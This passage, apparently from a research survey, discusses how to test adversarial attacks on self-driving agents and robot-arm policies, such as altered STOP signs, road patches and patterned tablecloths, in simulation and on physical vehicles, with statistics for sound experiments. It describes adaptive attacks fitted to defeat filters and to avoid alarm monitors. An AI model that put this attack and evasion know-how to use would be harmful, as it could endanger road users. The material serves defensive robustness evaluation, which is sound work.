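Defences also have a time limit, which depends on where they run in the system. A filter that cleans each image delays every decision. Sato and colleagues tested five such filters, including JPEG compression and blurring, on recorded drives with no time limit. At settings that didn't harm normal driving, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

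A monitor can run alongside the driving model without slowing it down, so the time it takes to detect an attack delays only the alarm. Sahu and colleagues suggest that their attack detector could trigger a safe halt. At 30 mph, a detection time of 50 ms would add 0.67 m to a stop that takes 30 m at gentle braking. Frequent false alarms that stop the car in traffic could be a larger problem than this small delay.

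Timing also affects attacks that distort only some of the images, such as every fourth one in some of Sahu and colleagues' runs. On a road, an agent that needs 200 ms per image would use only every fourth image from a camera running at 20 frames a second. An attack on every fourth image would then distort either all of the images the agent uses or none of them, depending on which image the attack starts with.

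### The on-board computer

Hardware-in-the-loop testing often begins with the on-board computer, as in *FaultGene*. The tester can then check whether programs sharing a processor delay one another and whether the model fits into memory.

*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of how to choose a model for one particular vehicle, shows that a model's computing time alone can be misleading. The study set a deadline of 1.2 s. DriveVA, the model with the highest score, met it when the researchers measured its median computing time with the vehicle parked. It missed the deadline when they included the time for getting the images in and the results out, and used the 95th percentile instead of the median. They conclude that computing time alone can rule a model out but can't show that it is fast enough.

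Developers may also have to change the model itself to fit limited memory and processing power. Ji and colleagues store some of the numbers in UniAD and VAD with 8 bits instead of 32 and combine calculations that normally run separately. They report that these and other changes make the models more than six times as fast, with similar accuracy. They did not test attacks, and an attack pattern fitted to the original model might work better or worse on the compressed one, so a tester should attack the version that will run in the vehicle.

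Removing parts of a model can have side effects that a single score does not show. When Ji and colleagues removed the module that marks the drivable area and other fixed features, UniAD's Driving Score rose slightly, but the car had more collisions, more than half of them with fixed structures.

An on-board computer is the cheapest of these additions, since a group needs only the computer, a cable and the software that connects it to the simulator. Other groups can easily reuse the code, but reproducing the timing is harder because it depends on the exact board, its drivers, its power settings and whatever else is running.

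### The camera

A physical camera adjusts its exposure, adds noise and blurs moving objects, and a printed pattern never exactly matches the colours in its file. Sato and colleagues tested these effects with OpenPilot's camera and a 1:12 scale paper road. They varied the light from 15 to 1,210 lux, roughly from dusk to midday on an overcast day.

In all but the two darkest conditions, the camera's automatic exposure kept the images at about the same brightness. This helped the attack, because the pattern looked much the same in images taken in different light. A simulator without automatic exposure could therefore make an attack seem more sensitive to the weather than it is. The test did not cover direct sunlight, which casts hard shadows and is about 90 times as bright as the brightest condition tested.

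The camera stood still, so the steering commands didn't affect the next image. To close the loop, a tester could point the camera at a screen showing the simulator's output, but the screen's brightness, colours and refresh rate would then become part of the test.

The equipment, which consists of the camera, an office printer and two studio lights, is fairly cheap. Most of the effort goes into calibration. Sato and colleagues had to measure how each printed shade of grey looked to the camera and correct the pattern to match. Another group can download the pattern but must repeat the measurements if it uses a different printer, camera or light.

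### The vehicle and its network

The control units in a car exchange messages over a shared network called a CAN bus. Testers can include this network without a whole car. One set-up connects CARLA to four physical control units arranged according to PASTA, Toyota's open design for security research. A false message on the physical network can change how the simulated car drives, and the simulated drive produces traffic on the physical network. Testers can use this set-up to see how the units react to altered messages, but not to measure how long a steering motor takes to turn the wheels.

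*DrivingBench* (2026) measured that delay in a Toyota Corolla driven by general-purpose vision-language models. The steering wheel took a median of 1.9 s to complete 90% of a steering change when the car was rolling. It took 4.0 s from rest because the power steering turned the wheel only once the car was moving.

The car kept moving while a model was thinking, as long as a command was still running. The fastest model, Astra, typically took 4.9 s from its previous request to its next driving command, and the slowest, Fable, took 22.2 s. When the car accepted a command from Astra, it had typically driven about 4 m since the latest camera image the model had seen. Fable never replaced a command that was still running, so the car stopped between commands and often had to steer from rest, when the wheel was slowest to respond. The model's slow thinking therefore made the steering slower too,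 which would not happen in a simulator that waits for the model and turns the wheels immediately.

A complete car also contains software that the simulator may lack. Sato and colleagues used their Camry to include its automatic emergency braking and other assistance features, which their simulator did not have. For safety, they fed recorded lane-detection errors into OpenPilot instead of putting a patch on the road, so the test covered the steering and the car's safety features but not the camera or the lane-detection model. They had no access to a private test site, and OpenPilot would not engage below about 28 mph.

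Much smaller machines can show some of the same physical effects. Gu, Jia and Choset (2019), in *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, built a rig of two pendulums, each with one motor for the learning agent and another to disturb it. They trained the agent in simulation first because physical training is slow, breaks equipment and requires a reset after every attempt. Small self-driving cars such as DonkeyCar and F1TENTH have real sensors and motors and cost less than a full-size vehicle.

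For a full-size car, the main practical choice is between a commercial model and an open system. Commercial cars are easy to buy, but their closed software makes it difficult to explain a failure or reproduce a test. In 2025, a team led by Waseda University in Japan installed the open system Autoware in a car that accepts steering, throttle and brake commands over its CAN bus. *A Practical Guide to Building a White-Box End-to-End Autonomous Driving Testbed*, by Tsuruoka, Nomoto and colleagues, describes the work. The team wanted to trace how an attack on one component changes the car's control, and their demonstration includes tests of emergency stopping and of attacks on pedestrian detection.

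They emphasise the lack of documentation for connecting open driving software to a physical car, so they describe the problems they encountered and how they solved them. This is probably the most useful thing they could share, since the car itself can't be distributed online. A group with a different vehicle would still have to adapt the commands, measure the delays in its steering and brakes, and find a safe place to drive.

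## How well simulated results match physical tests

A simulator can mislead a tester in two ways. It may show a car stopping at an altered STOP sign that a physical car would drive past. Lambertenghi and colleagues call this false confidence, because the tester misses a real failure. The simulator may also show a failure that would not happen on a road, which they call a false alarm. False confidence can put people in danger, whereas a false alarm mostly wastes the time engineers spend searching the driving software for a fault that lies in the simulator.

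To find out how often each error occurs, a tester has to run the same tests in the simulator and with a physical vehicle or robot, and sort the pairs of results:

| | Physical run passes | Physical run fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated run passes** | agreement | false confidence |
| **Simulated run fails** | false alarm | agreement |

A team that repeats only its simulated failures on the test track fills in only the bottom row. It learns how many of those failures were false alarms, but nothing about false confidence, because it never repeats a test that the simulated car passed.

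The error rates also depend on which tests the team chooses. If the simulated car stops 5 m before the line, the physical car will probably stop in time too, but when the margin is only 10 cm, a small error in the simulated tyre grip can reverse the result. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the whole table and to separate routine tests from those close to the limit. A tester who worries most about false confidence can also require a safety margin, for example by counting a simulated stop as a pass only if the car has 2 m to spare. This reduces false confidence but causes more false alarms.

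### What 235 studies compared

Few studies report the kind of result that such a table needs. Lambertenghi and colleagues selected their 235 studies of the reality gap from 4,195 publications and recorded what each one measured:

| Family of measures | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data and perception, such as detection accuracy | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration or steering | 37 |
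| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies used more than one of these families, and three used all four. A study that measures only the images can't show whether differences in them would change the car's driving or the test result. A study that measures several things can show this only if the researchers also check whether one difference causes the next. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many studies made that check.

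Building a simulator from real data is different from checking its results against physical tests. Suppose a team reconstructs a junction from recorded drives and then simulates a pedestrian stepping into the road. The buildings and lane markings are accurate, but nobody has shown that a physical car would brake as the simulated one does. Checking this requires a physical car and a safe substitute for the pedestrian.

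The mapping therefore classifies each study twice, once by the method it proposes and once by what the researchers compared that method with. The 48 studies where everything was simulated are counted by their method, so some of those teams may still have checked their results against reality. For the comparison, 55 studies used real scenes, real sensing and real vehicle control, of which 50 included physical experiments and five relied on recordings. Another 49 used real scenes and sensor data but no vehicle control, which is enough to check whether a simulated camera image is accurate but not whether a car stops.

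Fourteen studies compared simulated results only with other simulated results. Two simulators can produce matching results because they share the same mistake, such as assuming dry tyres on a wet road, so a match is weak evidence of how a physical car would behave.

### The PASS correlation

The physical check of PASS, the platform for testing attacks on driving software, covered only sign detection. Shen and colleagues printed one altered STOP sign, fixed it over a portable sign and placed it on a reserved dead-end road. They recorded 20 drives towards it, simulated a road with similar geometry, and compared the real and simulated sign detections. The correlation averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80. They call any correlation above 0.5 strong, citing a textbook on statistics for the behavioural sciences, and conclude that the simulator is accurate enough for this kind of security test.

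The square of a correlation gives the share of the variance that a straight-line relationship accounts for. Here

$$0.75^2 = 0.5625,$$

so about 44% of the variance in the detections remains unexplained. For the best of the 20 drives the figure is 36%, and for the worst 62%.

Even the explained part of the variation may have little to do with the attack. A sign looks bigger as the car approaches, so detectors usually find it more easily at close range, in both simulated and real images. The two sets of results will therefore tend to rise together and correlate, even if the altered pattern has a much larger or smaller effect in simulation than in reality. Comparing detections at the same distance would remove this effect.

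A correlation also does not measure consistent differences between simulated and physical results. If the simulated detection rate were half the physical one at every distance, the correlation would still be 1.

It is easy to construct a case in which the correlation is 0.75 and the car's behaviour differs. Take the last 30 m before a STOP sign. Suppose the simulated detector finds the sign in every frame from 15 m onward, and the physical one only from 10.8 m onward. If the frames are evenly spaced, the detectors find the sign in shares *a* = 0.50 and *b* = 0.36 of them, and the correlation between the two series is

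$$r = \sqrt{\frac{b\,(1-a)}{a\,(1-b)}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.36 \times 0.50}{0.50 \times 0.64}} = 0.75.$$

The planner in PASS brakes at 3.4 m/s², so a car travelling at 20 mph needs 11.8 m to stop. The simulated car detects the sign early enough. The physical car detects it too late and stops about a metre past the line, even if the tracker adds no delay. The simulation would therefore give false confidence in the physical car. If the physical detector were the better of the two, the simulation would give a false alarm instead, with the same correlation between simulated and physical results.

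Shen and colleagues also used their simulator to repeat a published physical test of the same attack, at 15 combinations of distance and angle. The attack fooled the detector in both tests at 11 of these positions and in neither test at three. At the remaining position, 25 feet straight ahead, it worked only in the simulator, which counts as a false alarm. There was no false confidence, meaning no position where the attack worked only in the physical test.

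Agreement at 14 of 15 positions is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the positions were independent, the true false-alarm rate could, at one-sided 95% confidence, be as high as 34% (one case among 12 simulated failures), and the true rate of false confidence as high as 63% (no cases among three simulated passes). These results also concern only the detector, and nobody used the platform's physical vehicles to test whether the car would stop.

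Shen and colleagues also argue that an attack meant for practical use should work in different environments, and that a simulator is just another environment. This is reasonable for attacks that succeed in the simulator, but less helpful for attacks that fail there, since the simulator may be the reason they fail. In the Carnegie Mellon study of leaderboard agents, for instance, a pattern stopped the simulated car only after the researchers corrected for the way CARLA renders colours.

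### Physical trials with a robot arm

The robot-arm benchmark *LIBERO-VPro* comes with 200 physical runs, about one for every thousand simulated ones. The physical runs used a Franka Research 3 arm with a fixed camera and a wrist camera. Two models, π0.5 and LaWAM, each did two tasks: picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, and moving a box from one side to the other. Each model did each task ten times under normal conditions and ten times under each of four disturbances.

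The table lists the physical success rates, pooled over both tasks, next to the corresponding simulated rates. All values are percentages, and each physical value comes from 20 runs.

| Condition | π0.5, simulated | π0.5, physical | LaWAM, simulated | LaWAM, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 97 | 100 | 99 | 80 |
| No image from the fixed camera | 43 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Cameras disagree on whether the target is there | 57 | 15 | 61 | 0 |
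| Another object in the target's usual place | 22 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Old images from the fixed camera | 21 | 60 | 10 | 35 |

Every disturbance lowered the success of both models, in simulation and on the physical arm. *LIBERO-VPro* describes the physical results as broadly consistent with the simulated trends, but the order of severity differed. For π0.5, old images did the most damage in simulation and the least on the arm. For LaWAM, disagreement between cameras was the mildest disturbance in simulation but prevented every success on the arm. A team that used the simulated results to decide which weakness to fix first could have chosen badly.

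Chance does not explain all of this difference. If π0.5's true success rate without the fixed camera were 43%, one success or none in 20 runs would occur in about two of every 10,000 such experiments. But the difference does not measure the simulator's error either, because the physical tasks are not copies of the simulated ones and most of the simulated figures average over several versions of a disturbance. For example, the delayed images on the physical arm were only one planning cycle late and never frozen.

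The task also made a large difference. With old images, π0.5 moved the box in all ten runs but completed the pick-and-place task in only two. *LIBERO-VPro* suggests that moving the box has fewer stages and so depends less on up-to-date images. With only ten runs per combination, the individual success rates are imprecise.

The physical runs do not clearly show which model is more robust. Across all four disturbances, π0.5 succeeded in 17 of 80 runs and LaWAM in 7 of 80, but ten of π0.5's successes came from the box-moving task with old images. Without those runs, π0.5 succeeded in 7 of 70 and LaWAM in 3 of 70.

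### A tablecloth that works in one simulator

Many attacks on robot controllers have not been physically tested. *RefCloth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a patterned tablecloth that makes a robot arm fail at its task, for instance by putting the wrong object in a basket. The attacker needs full access to one model, OpenVLA-OFT, but can attack others by changing only the cloth. In 400 simulated episodes per model, π0 succeeded 76% of the time with a plain cloth and 13% with the patterned one. For π0.5, the rates were 93% and 49%. Random patterns of similar strength lowered success rates much less.

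Liu and colleagues leave printed cloths to future work, along with the effects of real lighting, folds in the fabric and camera calibration. Their simulated experiments give some idea of how sensitive such an attack can be to differences in rendering. They optimised the pattern with one renderer and tested it in LIBERO's own. Even with a plain cloth, switching renderers changed the model's internal features by 9% to 26%. With the patterned cloth, π0.5 succeeded in 62% of episodes when they ignored this difference during optimisation and in 49% when they corrected for it.

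Although both renderers drew the same scene, a tester who had used the uncorrected pattern would have overestimated π0.5's robustness. A physical camera will differ from either renderer in other ways, so the pattern might lose much of its effect when printed. An attacker might regain some of that effect by optimising the pattern on photographs, but only a physical test could show whether either would happen.

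Such a test would need a plain cloth as a control. In the simulator, a plain cloth lowered π0's success rate on the longest tasks from 79% to 43% without any attack. A team that compared the patterned cloth only with a bare table would wrongly attribute the cloth's own effect to the pattern.

### Small vehicles and rankings of robot policies

Scaled-down cars make it affordable to run the same tests in simulation and on a physical vehicle. *Mind the Gap!*, by Stocco and colleagues, compared a small physical car with its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its surroundings. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite the study as evidence that failures found in simulation may transfer only partially to the physical platform. Partial transfer is informative here because a small car on an indoor track is much easier to simulate accurately than a full-size car in traffic.

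Only one of the 235 studies in the mapping investigates whether results from a small car carry over to a large one. A small car differs in weight, tyres and braking distance, so it is better for testing a camera model than for testing a prediction of whether a two-tonne car will stop.

Research on robot arms has gone further in testing whether a simulator ranks systems correctly. SimplerEnv, the set of simulated tasks in which an attack raised a model's success with a Coke can, was built for this purpose. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), its developers Xuanlin Li, Kyle Hsu and colleagues adjusted the simulated images and the arm's controls to resemble existing physical set-ups, without building exact replicas, and ran the same policies (trained robot controllers) in both. They report a strong correlation between simulated and physical success. The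 simulator also reflected how sensitive the policies were to ordinary changes in the scene, but the team did not test adversarial attacks.

Besides the correlation, they use a measure of how badly the simulator misorders the policies. Let $R_i$ be the physical success rate of policy *i* and $S_i$ its simulated one. For each pair, the violation is

$$V_{ij} = |R_i - R_j| \quad \text{if the simulator reverses their order, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

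One metric measures how badly a simulator misranks policies. When the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the error is the gap between their physical success rates. Swapping policies at 80% and 75% counts as an error of 5 points, while swapping policies at 80% and 30% counts as 50. The metric takes the largest error for each policy and averages these over all policies. This is useful for a developer who only wants to pick the better policy, since a simulator can rank policies correctly even if all its success rates are too high.

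The number of policies limits how much such a study can prove, however many runs each policy gets. With five policies, an observed correlation of 0.95 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.4 to nearly 1 (the usual approximate 95% interval). Ranking is also easier when the policies differ a lot, so a simulator that separates a half-trained policy from a fully trained one may still fail to rank two good ones correctly.

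Even if a simulator ranks policies in undisturbed scenes the same way physical tests do, its ranking may not match under attack. An attack may exploit details that hardly matter otherwise, such as the exact shade of a printed pattern. To trust the simulator's ranking under attack, a tester would have to compare several policies with the attack present, both in simulation and in physical tests.

### Commercial cars

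The most direct evidence on whether attacks developed on research models also work on production cars comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which tested published attacks on the traffic-sign recognition of commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time on a particular function of a particular system, but this success did not generalise, and overall success rates were much lower than results on academic models had suggested.

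They identify a likely reason, which they call spatial memorization. Once the car has recognised a sign at some location, it remembers the sign until it has passed that location, however many frames it misses the sign in. The trackers in the earlier experiments delete a sign after a certain number of missed frames.

This makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose the car takes *n* images while it is close enough to read a sign, and a single detection is enough for it to remember the sign. If an attack hides the sign in each image with probability *p*, or creates a false sign in each image with probability *q*, and the images are independent, then

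$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{false sign appears}) = 1-(1-q)^n.$$

With 50 images, an attack that hides the sign in 90% of them succeeds against the whole system only 0.5% of the time, while an attack that creates a false sign in 10% of them succeeds 99.5% of the time. The true figures will be less extreme, because neighbouring images are similar and a system may require several detections before it accepts a sign, but hiding a sign would still be harder than creating a false one.

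In this case the main problem is probably the simulated software's lack of this memory, rather than the quality of the simulator's images. Even with perfect images, a test on a research system without the memory would produce false alarms about hidden signs and might underestimate the danger of fake ones. Adding the memory to the simulated software would reduce these errors.

The explanation is partly an inference, because the researchers could observe the closed software only from the outside. They also measured the sign-recognition system's output rather than the car's response, which varies between cars. Some cars only show a remembered sign on the dashboard, so a false one is a nuisance, but a car that brakes for a false sign could cause a crash.

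### What a simulator can support

Testers use simulators to support three claims: that a failure exists, that one system is more robust than another, and that failures happen at a certain rate on the road. Each successive claim requires much more physical evidence.

Reproducing a simulated failure once in a physical test is enough to show that it can happen, provided that the same system passes the same test without the disturbance. The simulated scenarios don't have to be typical of traffic, because the claim is only that the failure is possible. An unsuccessful attempt to reproduce the failure is much weaker evidence that it can't happen. If it occurs in 10% of physical runs, a team needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and ten runs would miss it about a third of the time.

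Simulated results can show that one system is more robust than another even if the simulator's success rates are wrong, as long as the errors affect both systems about equally. This condition fails if, for example, one system relies on the camera and the other on LiDAR, and the simulator renders LiDAR more accurately. The evidence should therefore include physical runs of both systems under the same disturbance.

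Smaller differences between two systems take more physical runs to detect. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a team needs about 39 runs per system to distinguish success rates of 50% and 80%, and about 356 to distinguish 60% and 70%. None of the physical experiments described above on the robustness of robot policies or driving agents used close to 356 runs per system.

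*How often failures occur on the road.* A tester who searches for dangerous scenarios will find failures far more often than ordinary drivers meet them. An estimate of frequency therefore has to start from scenarios that represent ordinary driving, or to weight each scenario by how common it is. The tester must then correct for both of the simulator's errors. If *s* is the share of representative simulated runs that fail, the physical failure rate is

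$$F = s\,P(\text{physical failure} \mid \text{simulated failure}) + (1-s)\,P(\text{physical failure} \mid \text{simulated pass}).$$

Suppose the simulated car fails in 100 of 10,000 representative trips. Physical tests show that 60% of these failures are real, and that 0.5% of the simulated passes would fail on the road. The expected number of physical failures is then about 110, of which the simulator caught 60 and missed about 50. It missed almost half of the physical failures even though 99.5% of its passes were correct.

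To show with 95% confidence that the rate of false confidence is below 0.5%, a team would need 598 physical runs of scenarios that passed in simulation, without a single failure. More simulated runs can't replace these physical runs, because they reduce only the random error in *s*. If the simulator's tyre grip is wrong, the error affects every simulated run.

A good simulator can still reduce the number of physical runs. Lambertenghi and colleagues point to Sim2Val, a method that combines the two kinds of test with a standard statistical technique called control variates. A team runs *n* tests both physically and in simulation, and a much larger set of *N* tests in simulation only. If $\bar Y_n$ is the average physical result and $\bar X$ the average simulated one, the estimate is

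$$\hat\mu = \bar Y_n - \beta\,(\bar X_n - \bar X_N).$$

The term in brackets shows whether the *n* paired tests happened to be harder or easier than usual, and $\beta$ sets how strongly to correct for this. With the best choice of $\beta$ and a very large *N*, the variance of the estimate falls to $1-\rho^2$ times the variance from the physical runs alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the paired results. At a correlation of 0.75 this is 44%, so 100 paired runs would be as informative as about 229 physical runs without the simulator. To claim this saving for STOP signs, a team would have to measure the correlation on whether the car stops, because the correlation between detections in PASS can't be used instead.

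Lambertenghi and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of road driving to show that a self-driving car's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers. Even a large reduction in that distance would leave an impractical amount of driving.

Safety assessors already accept simulated evidence for narrower claims. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has a virtual testing protocol that combines a check of the simulation model with physical verification. The protocol permits idealised perception, in which the simulated car may be given the correct positions of other road users instead of detecting them. A car can therefore earn a valid result for braking and steering without evidence that it would recognise an altered sign.

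## Designing a test that others can repeat

The following example tests whether a driving agent copes with an altered sign, in a way that other groups can check. It uses two open agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, A and B. Each drives towards a STOP sign in CARLA many times, with and without a defence, a filter that smooths every camera image before it reaches the agent's model. Such filters gave almost no protection against the road patch of Sato and colleagues, so a sound test should at least be able to detect a useless filter. A run counts as a failure if the car crosses the stop line without stopping.

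### The claim, the attacker and the system

The group writes down its claim before the first run, for instance that the filter lowers the share of failures at altered signs even if the attacker knows about the filter. The experiment below has 18 conditions, which allow 153 pairwise comparisons. Even if the conditions did not differ, tests at the 5% level would report seven or eight differences on average. A group that picks its claim after the runs can present one of these false differences as its finding.

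Next, the group decides what access the attacker has. In this example, the attacker can print a pattern on the face of the sign and knows the filter and the weights of the agent's model, but can't tamper with the other sensors or the software. If the group doesn't specify this, nobody can tell whether a later attack is stronger because it exploits a new weakness or only because the attacker has more access. Wong and colleagues suggest also describing what the attacker knows about the agent's other code and settings. An attacker who knows the threshold at which a rule overrides the model could aim for errors just below it.

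The group also has to define where the system begins and ends. Here it runs from the raw camera image to the brake command, including the filter, the controller and any rules. In the steering tests by Wong and colleagues, the same agent stayed in its lane with its rules on and left it with the rules off, so a result means little unless readers know what the system included. For a STOP sign, the map matters most, because an agent whose map marks the sign can stop without seeing it.

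### Baselines and controls

| Condition | Without filter | With filter | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same junction, no sign | yes | yes | Check that the car stops because of the sign |
| Plain sign | yes | yes | Baseline |
| Random pattern on the sign | yes | yes | Control for covering part of the sign |
| Pattern fitted to the agent without the filter | yes | yes | Ordinary attack |
| Pattern fitted to the agent with the filter | no | yes | Adaptive attack |

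This makes nine conditions per agent. Without runs on the plain sign, the group would blame the attack for failures that happen anyway. If an agent often fails on the plain sign, the attack can cause few additional failures, so the group should set a minimum in advance, say 95 stops in 100 runs. The filter needs its own baseline because smoothing the image may make the car miss plain signs.

The runs without a sign guard against the opposite mistake, which is to judge an agent robust when it ignores the sign. An agent that stops at every junction would withstand every attack in the table, and so would one that stops because it recognises the line painted on the road.

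The random pattern has the same size and contrast as the fitted one, and the group draws a new random pattern for each run. If random patterns cause as many failures as the fitted pattern, the optimiser has added nothing, and the agent fails because the sign is partly covered. That is also a serious weakness, but dirt or graffiti could trigger it without an attacker.

### An attack that takes the defence into account

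A test that uses only the ordinary pattern assumes the attacker doesn't know that the filter exists. Three of the eight papers with defences in the 2022 review by Shen and colleagues tested some form of adaptive attack, and all three reported that their defences held up. But the researchers who proposed each defence also chose the attacks on it, and they had little reason to keep looking for a stronger one. Someone else should therefore design the adaptive attack, using at least as much computing time as those researchers spent on the undefended agent.

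To adapt the attack to the filter, the attacker fits the pattern to the filter and the model together. If the defence were a monitor that raises an alarm, the attacker would also have to avoid setting it off, as in the experiment with DeepThinkVLA.

Two checks help detect a poor search. An attacker who knows about the filter can always fall back on the ordinary pattern, so the adapted pattern should do at least as well against the filtered agent. If it does worse, the search has failed, and the group should report the ordinary pattern's result as the filtered agent's worst case so far. The group can also gradually enlarge the pattern until it covers the whole face of the sign, at which point a car that relies on reading the sign should fail nearly every time. If it doesn't, the attack code or the description of the system probably contains an error.

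The group should choose the strongest pattern on one set of scenarios and measure its effect on another. Otherwise, the measured effect will partly reflect luck in the selection. It should also repeat the whole search a few times, since 100 runs with one pattern show how the result varies between scenes but not between searches.

### Time limit and measurements

The test gives the agent and the filter together a fixed time per image, for example 100 ms on a named computer, and a command that takes longer is applied late. Without this limit, the delay from a filter that takes a full second would not affect the results. Shen and colleagues found negligible delay for four of the eight defence papers. A fifth defence could not keep up with its sensors, and the other three papers gave too little information to judge the delay.

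The group can make the delays repeatable by recording them once on the target computer and replaying the same sequence in a simulator that waits for the agent. The replayed delays no longer depend on how difficult each scene is, so the group should also do a smaller set of runs with live timing.

At the system level, the group records whether the car failed and how far from the line it stopped. At the component level, it logs the model's output in every frame, such as the planned speed, and the brake command the car received. If it recorded only failures, it couldn't distinguish a pattern that never fooled the model from one that fooled the model but not the controller.

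### The physical check

The group then repeats some scenarios with a physical car, including some that the simulated car passed, to check whether the physical car passes them too.

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recommend writing the success criteria in advance, matching the starting conditions, alternating between the systems within one session, and not telling the evaluator which system is running. In one of their experiments, a robot folded a shirt successfully in 13 of 20 runs, but after someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed all eight runs from the same starting positions. If they had tested a rival system only after the reorganisation, any difference in results could have come from the change in the room rather than from the systems.

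For the STOP sign, the team should alternate plain, random and fitted patterns within the same hour, so that all get similar light. One person mounts the sign, and another judges the run from a video that shows only the wheels and the line. The team must use a closed track, since an altered sign on a public road could mislead other people's cars.

### How many runs

If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

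$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Zero failures in 45 runs therefore put an upper limit of about 6.7% on the failure rate, and zero in 300 runs put it at 1%. In the trial of PASS, two of the three attacks caused no violations in 45 combinations of speed, light and weather. If Shen and colleagues ran each combination once, the 6.7% limit applies to the average violation rate across all 45 combinations. Each speed then had only nine runs, for which the exact limit is 28%. The limit at each speed matters because the third attack succeeded at only one speed.

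The formula assumes that every run is a new draw from the scenarios in the claim. A deterministic simulator that starts from the same state with the same random seed (the number that fixes all of a program's random choices) returns the same result every time. Three hundred repeats then give no more information than one run, and one run without failure leaves an upper limit of 95% on the failure rate. The group has to vary something that the claim covers, such as the starting position, the traffic or the angle of the sun.

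In practice, repeats may differ slightly. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, note that closed-loop runs don't match down to the last bit. But such repeats mostly measure numerical noise. Suppose a group runs each of 100 seeds three times, and the correlation between outcomes of the same seed is 0.8. The effective number of runs is

$$\frac{100\times 3}{1+(3-1)\times 0.8} \approx 115,$$

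so the 200 extra runs are worth about 15 new seeds. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a study of a robot controller with three paired runs per seed, handles this by resampling whole seeds when it calculates its intervals. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which a robot does several jobs in a row, makes the same point about jobs within one run, because each starts from the state in which the previous one left the scene.

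### Reporting an interval

When there are a few failures, the familiar interval of plus or minus two standard errors works badly. With 3 failures in 100 runs, it stretches from −0.3% to 6.3%, although a failure rate can't be negative. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends the Wilson interval or the exact Clopper–Pearson interval for rates near 0 or 1. With $\hat p$ for the observed rate and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is

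$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

A good report would give the number of failures, the number of seeds and the type of interval, as in "3 failures in 100 seeds (3%, 95% Wilson interval 1.0% to 8.5%)", so that readers can recalculate the interval.

Success rates estimated from only a few runs are very imprecise. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot arms, runs each task ten times and notes that a success rate near 50% is then uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. It recommends at least 100 runs for claims about a single task.

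### Pairing runs by seed

To compare two conditions, the group should run both on the same seeds. Some junctions and lighting conditions are hard for any agent, and pairing the runs removes this shared difficulty from the comparison. The traffic and the agent should use separate random number streams. Otherwise, an agent that draws one extra random number would face different traffic, and the runs would no longer match.

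Suppose that agent A fails 20 times in 100 seeds without the filter and 12 times with it. Treated as two unrelated sets of runs, these results have a p-value of 0.12, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise 12% of the time if the filter had no effect. Now suppose the logs show that 11 seeds failed both times, *b* = 9 failed only without the filter, and *c* = 1 failed only with it. McNemar's test uses only the ten seeds where the outcomes differ. If the filter had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, so

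$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c} = \frac{2\,(1+10)}{1024} \approx 0.02.$$

*When One Step Is Enough* (2026), which compares robot controllers from matched starting conditions, uses this exact form when fewer than 25 pairs disagree. The group should also report the size of the effect, which here is 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 14.

The totals alone would not have shown whether the difference was statistically significant. With the same totals, if only two seeds had failed both times, 18 would have failed only without the filter and 10 only with it, and the p-value would be 0.19. Jiang and colleagues examined claims of record results on LIBERO, where papers usually publish only averages. They could prove from the averages that 19.8% of the improvements were statistically significant. Many of the others may be real, but nobody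 can check without the outcome of each run.

The number of seeds needed depends on the difference *d* that the group wants to detect and on the share $\psi$ of seeds where the outcomes disagree. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference,

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}.$$

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, assumes that 30% of pairs disagree and calculates that detecting a difference of 20 points takes 57 pairs. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 233 pairs, or about 115 if only 15% disagree. The survey found no published figures for the share of pairs that disagree, so a group should estimate it in a pilot with a few dozen seeds.

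The group should also fix the number of runs in advance. If it checks the p-value after every run and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05, it will report a difference far more than 5% of the time when none exists. Sequential tests allow repeated checks, which is most useful when each run is expensive, as on the track. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends these tests to scores finer than success or failure. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a continuous score can establish a difference in 18 trials that would take 80 trials with a yes-or-no score. For the car, the score could be how far from the line it stopped.

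### What to release

A second group should be able to repeat the experiment without writing to the first. It needs:

- **Code and settings**, including the attack, the filter, the scoring and the script that produces the published tables.
- **Model weights** for both agents, or a link and a checksum (a short fingerprint calculated from the file) if the licence forbids copying.
- **Scenarios and seeds** in one list that names every run. Chen and colleagues identify the list for their robot benchmark by a checksum and also print the exact strength of each disturbance.
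- **Logs** with the outcome and stopping distance of every run, including failed and excluded ones.
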